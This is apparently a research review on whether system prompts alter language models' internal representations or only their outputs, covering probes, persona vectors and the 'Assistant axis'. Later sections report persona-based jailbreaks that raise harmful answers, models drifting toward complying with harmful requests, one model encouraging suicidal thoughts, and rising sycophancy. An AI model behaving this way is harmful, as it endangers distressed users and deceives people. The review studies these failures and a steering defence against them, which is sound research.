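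If system prompts change representations, a model told to be empathic encodes a distressed message differently than the same model told to be brief. If they change only outputs, the model encodes the message the same way in both cases, and the instruction takes effect later, when the model uses that encoding to write a reply.

| Position | Representations view | Outputs view |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The instruction changes how well a probe detects distress, or the direction along which distress varies | Probes and directions carry over from one instruction to another |
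| Tokens just before the reply | States differ, partly because the message's states differ | States differ because they combine the same message with another instruction |
| Reply | Tone differs | Tone differs |

Only the user's message clearly separates the two views. Even there, any two system prompts will produce different activations, because attention at the user's tokens also draws on the earlier text. The question is which properties change. Suppose an instruction adds the same vector p to the state of every message. The difference-of-means direction for distress is then

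(mean of distressed + p) − (mean of neutral + p) = mean of distressed − mean of neutral,

which is the direction the model had without the instruction. Every message's score on a probe v moves by p · v, but the order of the messages stays the same. Such a shift can still affect the reply, because later layers receive a higher or lower distress score for every user. But an instruction changes how the model distinguishes distressed from neutral messages only if its effect depends on the message.

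### Emotional and calm instructions

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) had Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B reply to short Reddit-style posts under three conditions: no system prompt, "You are very emotional." and "You always remain calm and composed." A larger Qwen model then labeled each reply as neutral or as one of six emotions.

| Model and system prompt | Sad posts that got a sad reply | Sad replies that answered a sad post | Neutral posts that got a neutral reply |
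|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 56% | 50% | 83% |
| Qwen, emotional | 95% | 15% | 21% |
| Qwen, calm | 51% | 43% | 84% |
| Llama, none | 49% | 50% | 88% |
| Llama, emotional | 82% | 15% | 33% |
| Llama, calm | 51% | 44% | 83% |

Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the number of sad replies per sad post. With the emotional prompt, this ratio rose from 1.1 to 6.5 in Qwen and from 1.0 to 5.6 in Llama, so most of the additional sad replies went to users who were not sad. The prompt changed the models' default tone much more than it improved how well their replies matched the user's mood. The calm prompt made little difference because both models already answered most neutral posts neutrally.

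Zhang and Zhong conclude that simple system prompts can influence a model's internal states. But in this experiment they classified only the model's replies, which would change whether the prompts altered its internal representations or only its outputs.

In a separate experiment, they trained probes to identify a post's emotion from the state at the last token after the final layer.

| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template |
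|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 69.1% | 70.4% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73.1% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.9% | 75.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.5% | 71.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.5% | 71.5% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 73.7% | 77.2% |

They infer that tuning sharpens the representation of emotion, but on plain text tuning raised accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points in the Qwen models and lowered it by 1.8 to 4.1 points in the Llama models. Accuracy was highest with the chat template in all seven models, but the template also moves the last token from the end of the user's post to the start of the assistant's turn. The gain from the template therefore shows that emotion is easy to read where the reply begins, not that the tuned model encodes the post better.

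### Blocking attention to an instruction

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, tested language models on five yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, contains a stereotype or fits common knowledge. They put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four solved examples. They then trained separate probes to predict the correct judgment from the model's internal states for the text and for the answer.

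An instruction cannot affect how the models encode text that comes before it, so the second condition shows how they encode the text without that instruction. Across the three prompts, probe accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction at the text and 2.2 points at the answer. Probe accuracy at the answer also correlated with the models' own performance (Kendall's τ = 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match in rank), while probe accuracy at the text did not (τ = −0.15).

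The match at the answer is less informative than it seems, because the answer is the word "yes" or "no" and a probe there can detect which word the model wrote. Agreement between these probes and the models' answers was highest in the early layers, where the state still consists mostly of the word itself.

Waldis and colleagues obtained better evidence by preventing all later tokens from attending to the instruction. Answer accuracy fell by 58 points, while probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the text and 3.0 at the answer. The models had averaged about 66% with the instruction first, so their accuracy fell to about 8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Most replies must no longer have been "yes" or "no", so much of the drop reflects a missing answer format.

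When the researchers blocked attention only from the text to the instruction, the answers' score fell by just 4 points. The question and answer positions could still use the instruction, and the answers depended little on whether the instruction had changed how the text was encoded. This strongly supports the outputs view for these judgments.

Instruction tuning had a similar effect. It barely changed probe accuracy at the text, apart from a slight rise in the upper layers, but greatly increased accuracy at the answer.

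Laubrock found another way in which tuning changes how a model's answers use the prompt. In the experiments on human and AI authorship, some prompts stated what share of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge would compute

log-odds of AI = evidence from the text + log-odds of the stated share,

so the stated share should move every judgment by the same amount without changing how the judge reads the text. Base models moved by less than this amount and most post-trained models by more. Part of the increase reflects the wider spread of the post-trained models' log-odds in general.

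### Truth directions with and without a question

Probe accuracy can stay the same even if the direction the probe finds rotates. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested for this rotation in four tuned Llama and Gemma models. They presented statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?", with "Answer:" at the end. They trained a logistic probe for truth at every layer, on the last token of the prompt.

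In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for simple facts with and without the question were almost perpendicular, while different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. Probes fitted to the bare statements were also much less accurate at some layers when applied to statements with the question. The researchers subtracted the average state before fitting each probe, so a constant shift like the vector p cannot explain the difference in direction.

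These results seem to favor the representations view, but the two probes read different positions. The bare prompt ends with the statement's period, while the other ends with "Answer:". Poulis and colleagues replaced this colon with a period and found similar results, which rules out punctuation as the cause. But they were still probing a position after the statement, where the outputs view also predicts a change. To separate the views, they would have to probe the statement's own period in a prompt that puts the question first.

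Another of their findings fits the outputs view well. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements without a question and 1.0 with one. If the last token encodes the model's upcoming "yes" or "no", correct sums and true facts should have similar representations there, even if the model worked them out differently.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that low cosines also arise when researchers change only the wording used to build a direction. To build directions for whether a model is being tested, Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to present ordinary use, then wrapped the same tasks in all 36 combinations. Two directions from the same combination, computed on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two from different combinations had an average cosine of 0.37, or about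 68 degrees. This average was 0.35 when Noël used only the last token instead of averaging over the prompt.

The choice of wording could reverse a conclusion. Among four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between model size and how well the direction separated tests from ordinary use ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the combination. Noël presents this as a problem with the method and makes no claim about whether models represent being tested. The same problem affects any empathy direction built from one pair of instructions, as Cadile's was. A comparison of base and tuned models would need several pairs, so that researchers could compare the angle between the two models' directions with the angle between directions built from different wordings.

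### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied what happens when the system prompt and the user give incompatible instructions. They wrote 41 pairs of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". All eight tuned models followed their instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in 10% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 96% of cases. Llama followed the system prompt less often than it followed the same instruction placed first in the user's message.

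At the last prompt token, a probe predicted which side would win in Llama with 97% accuracy on a balanced sample. A baseline given only the instruction pair, the style of each message and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 80%. The probe's real advantage is probably smaller than 17 points, because the baseline only adds up the separate effects of these factors. If a model prefers JSON whoever asks for it, the winner depends on the combination of the pair and which instruction is in the system prompt, and a sum of separate effects cannot capture that. The model also predicts the first word of the reply at this token, and that word often reveals the outcome, so both views predict that a probe will succeed there.

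To steer Llama, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe for each of four instruction pairs at layer 12 and averaged the probe directions. Adding this average raised the share of coherent replies that complied with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes at that layer reached only 15.6%, so the direction that decoded best again steered poorly.

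It is less clear that the average direction means "follow the system prompt". For JSON versus prose and for past versus present tense, it worked with one instruction of the pair in the system prompt but not with the other, so it may have just favored one format or tense. For list styles and greetings, it worked with either instruction there. Llama must therefore still have had the system prompt's instruction available when it would normally have followed the user, and the direction changed which instruction it used.

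A request for warmth might work differently, because these pairs concern format, wording and style. None includes an instruction to be cold that conflicts with a user's need for comfort.

### Persona vectors before and during the reply

An instruction can take effect only if the model represents the instruction itself somewhere. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, reports that models build a compact representation of an instruction right after reading it, before seeing the query. This is compatible with the outputs view, because at later tokens the model can combine that representation with an unchanged encoding of the user's message.

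Persona vectors are a way to measure which character trait an instruction asks for. A group led by Chen introduced them in 2025, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers have a model answer questions under instructions that induce a trait and under others that suppress it. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or do not show the intended behavior. The persona vector is the difference-of-means direction between the two sets of answers.

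*Neural Transparency* (2025) uses persona vectors to show people what kind of chatbot they are designing. For each trait, a language model wrote 25 system prompts that asked for it at five levels. Before Llama 3.2 3B replied, the researchers projected its state at the prompt's last token onto the trait's persona vector. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in these scores for empathy, formality, sociality, humor and toxicity, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement.

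So a direction built from empathic replies is already active once the model has read an instruction to be empathic, before any user message. But the researchers compared the scores with the level of the trait that the prompt requested, not the level in later replies. The prompts also name or describe the trait, so the scores may partly reflect words associated with empathy. The researchers chose the layer that gave the best fit on these same prompts, which makes the percentages somewhat optimistic.

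In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used pairs of system prompts to build directions for states such as sad versus happy and bored versus interested, then tracked scores along these directions in conversations with eight tuned models. Asking a model to rate its own state moved the score at the start of its answer by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after the user's real next message. Asking about the length of its previous reply moved the score just as much. Readings at this position therefore need care, because a large change can come from the kind of answer the model is about to give, even when the question has nothing to do with emotion.

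Readings during the reply have a different problem, because the words the model has already written change its later states. The researchers instructed each model to answer "in the happiest way possible" or in the opposite way, then deleted the instruction and ran the model over the finished reply. The happier replies still scored higher, and tests on the other three states gave similar results, with median differences of 2.0 to 6.7 standard deviations. With the instruction gone, only the reply's own words could have caused this difference. Finding a persona vector in a reply therefore does not show that the instruction changed the model's representation of the user.

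### Persona vectors from base models

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor through the training of OLMo 3 7B. Base models are not trained to follow system prompts, so for each trait the researchers described a character who had it and let the model continue a story about that character. They then steered the model with the resulting vectors while it answered neutral prompts.

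Some vectors worked after only 0.22% of pretraining, although humor barely emerged by the end of it. Vectors from OLMo's base model, even from early checkpoints, also changed the tuned model's behavior. One of them can make the tuned model impolite, a trait for which there is otherwise almost no evidence across base and tuned models.

The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they steered the final model toward the same traits. As with Claude's emotion vectors, successful steering therefore does not show that post-training left the directions unchanged.

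Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". They base this on the size of the steering effect at each stage. SFT reduced the effect for impoliteness, and DPO reduced it for evil and sycophancy. But the effect is the difference between the steered and unsteered scores, so it also shrinks if the unsteered model shows more of the trait and its score has less room to rise. In the work on OLMo 3's preference data, sycophantic agreement rose during DPO, the same stage that reduced the steering effect. Both results can be right, but then the smaller effect is poor evidence that DPO reduced sycophancy. A changed readout could also weaken the model's response to the same steering.

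*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites the original persona vector work as evidence that fine-tuning moves a model along these directions, often in ways developers did not intend. Lambert describes using persona vectors to monitor a model's traits, and subtracting a vector to counter an unwanted change after fine-tuning.

### The Assistant axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the persona that post-training makes the default. They used system prompts to assign 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, to the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they averaged the model's middle-layer states over its replies. These averages varied most along a direction with fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end.

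The Assistant axis is the average state during default replies minus the average over all roles. One test of whether it affects behavior used system prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. These prompts raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5%–4.5% to 65.3%–88.5%. Steering toward the assistant end of the axis lowered the rate significantly, mostly because the models gave harmless answers and less because they refused.

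Empathy varies at least partly along a direction other than this axis. In Qwen, the third main direction ran from roles such as caregiver and counselor to roles such as hacker and spy, with the default assistant somewhere in the middle. Because this direction is perpendicular to the first by construction, a system prompt could make Qwen more caring without making it less of an assistant, at least as far as these directions describe its states.

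For Gemma, Lu and colleagues also ran the base model on the tuned model's replies and found nearly identical main directions. They infer that the base model already had these dimensions. But both models processed the same text, and replies written as a ghost differ in vocabulary and style from those written as an analyst. The match shows that the base model can distinguish such texts, but it may not use the same directions when it writes.

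Lu and colleagues tested this more directly by steering. They took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models, which then completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. When the models described a personality, they more often chose words such as "friendly" and "kind". The direction is therefore already associated with helpful people in the base models, and post-training seems to have linked it to being an AI later. This fits re-weighting with some new associations better than building a new persona, though the researchers did not report the angle between axes computed separately in each model.

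The layers at which personas differ depend on how researchers define the personas and measure the differences. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) compared personas with different values and beliefs and found large differences only in the final third of the layers in several pretrained models. Some ethical views, such as moral nihilism and utilitarianism, overlapped there, while conservatism and liberalism were more distinct. Lu and colleagues could separate the roles they studied in the middle layer. The two findings are compatible because a direction can distinguish personas before the distance between them becomes large.

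### Emotional conversations and drift

A persona can also change without a system prompt. Lu and colleagues had three language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The three tuned models they talked to stayed near the assistant end while helping with code and text, but moved away from it when the simulated users worked through emotional problems or asked the models about their own nature.

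The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model therefore seems to respond mainly to what the user has just written, such as an admission of vulnerability, rather than changing gradually as the word "drift" suggests. However, the user's latest message itself depends on the earlier conversation.

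Lu and colleagues measured the states during the reply, so the movement may partly reflect a more emotional style of writing, as in Martorell and Bianchi's test with the deleted instruction. A more personal tone toward a distressed user is not necessarily a failure. However, Lu and colleagues found that the further a first request moved Qwen from the assistant end, the more likely it was to comply with a harmful second request (r = 0.39 to 0.52). In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

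To prevent this, they set a lower limit τ on the state's projection onto the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If v has length 1, τ is 2 and the projection is 1.2, the formula adds 0.8v and brings the projection up to 2. A projection of 3 stays as it is. Applying this limit across 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama lowered harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% and prevented the harmful reply in the simulated conversation. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. None of these tests measured whether the limit made the models' replies to upset users less warm.
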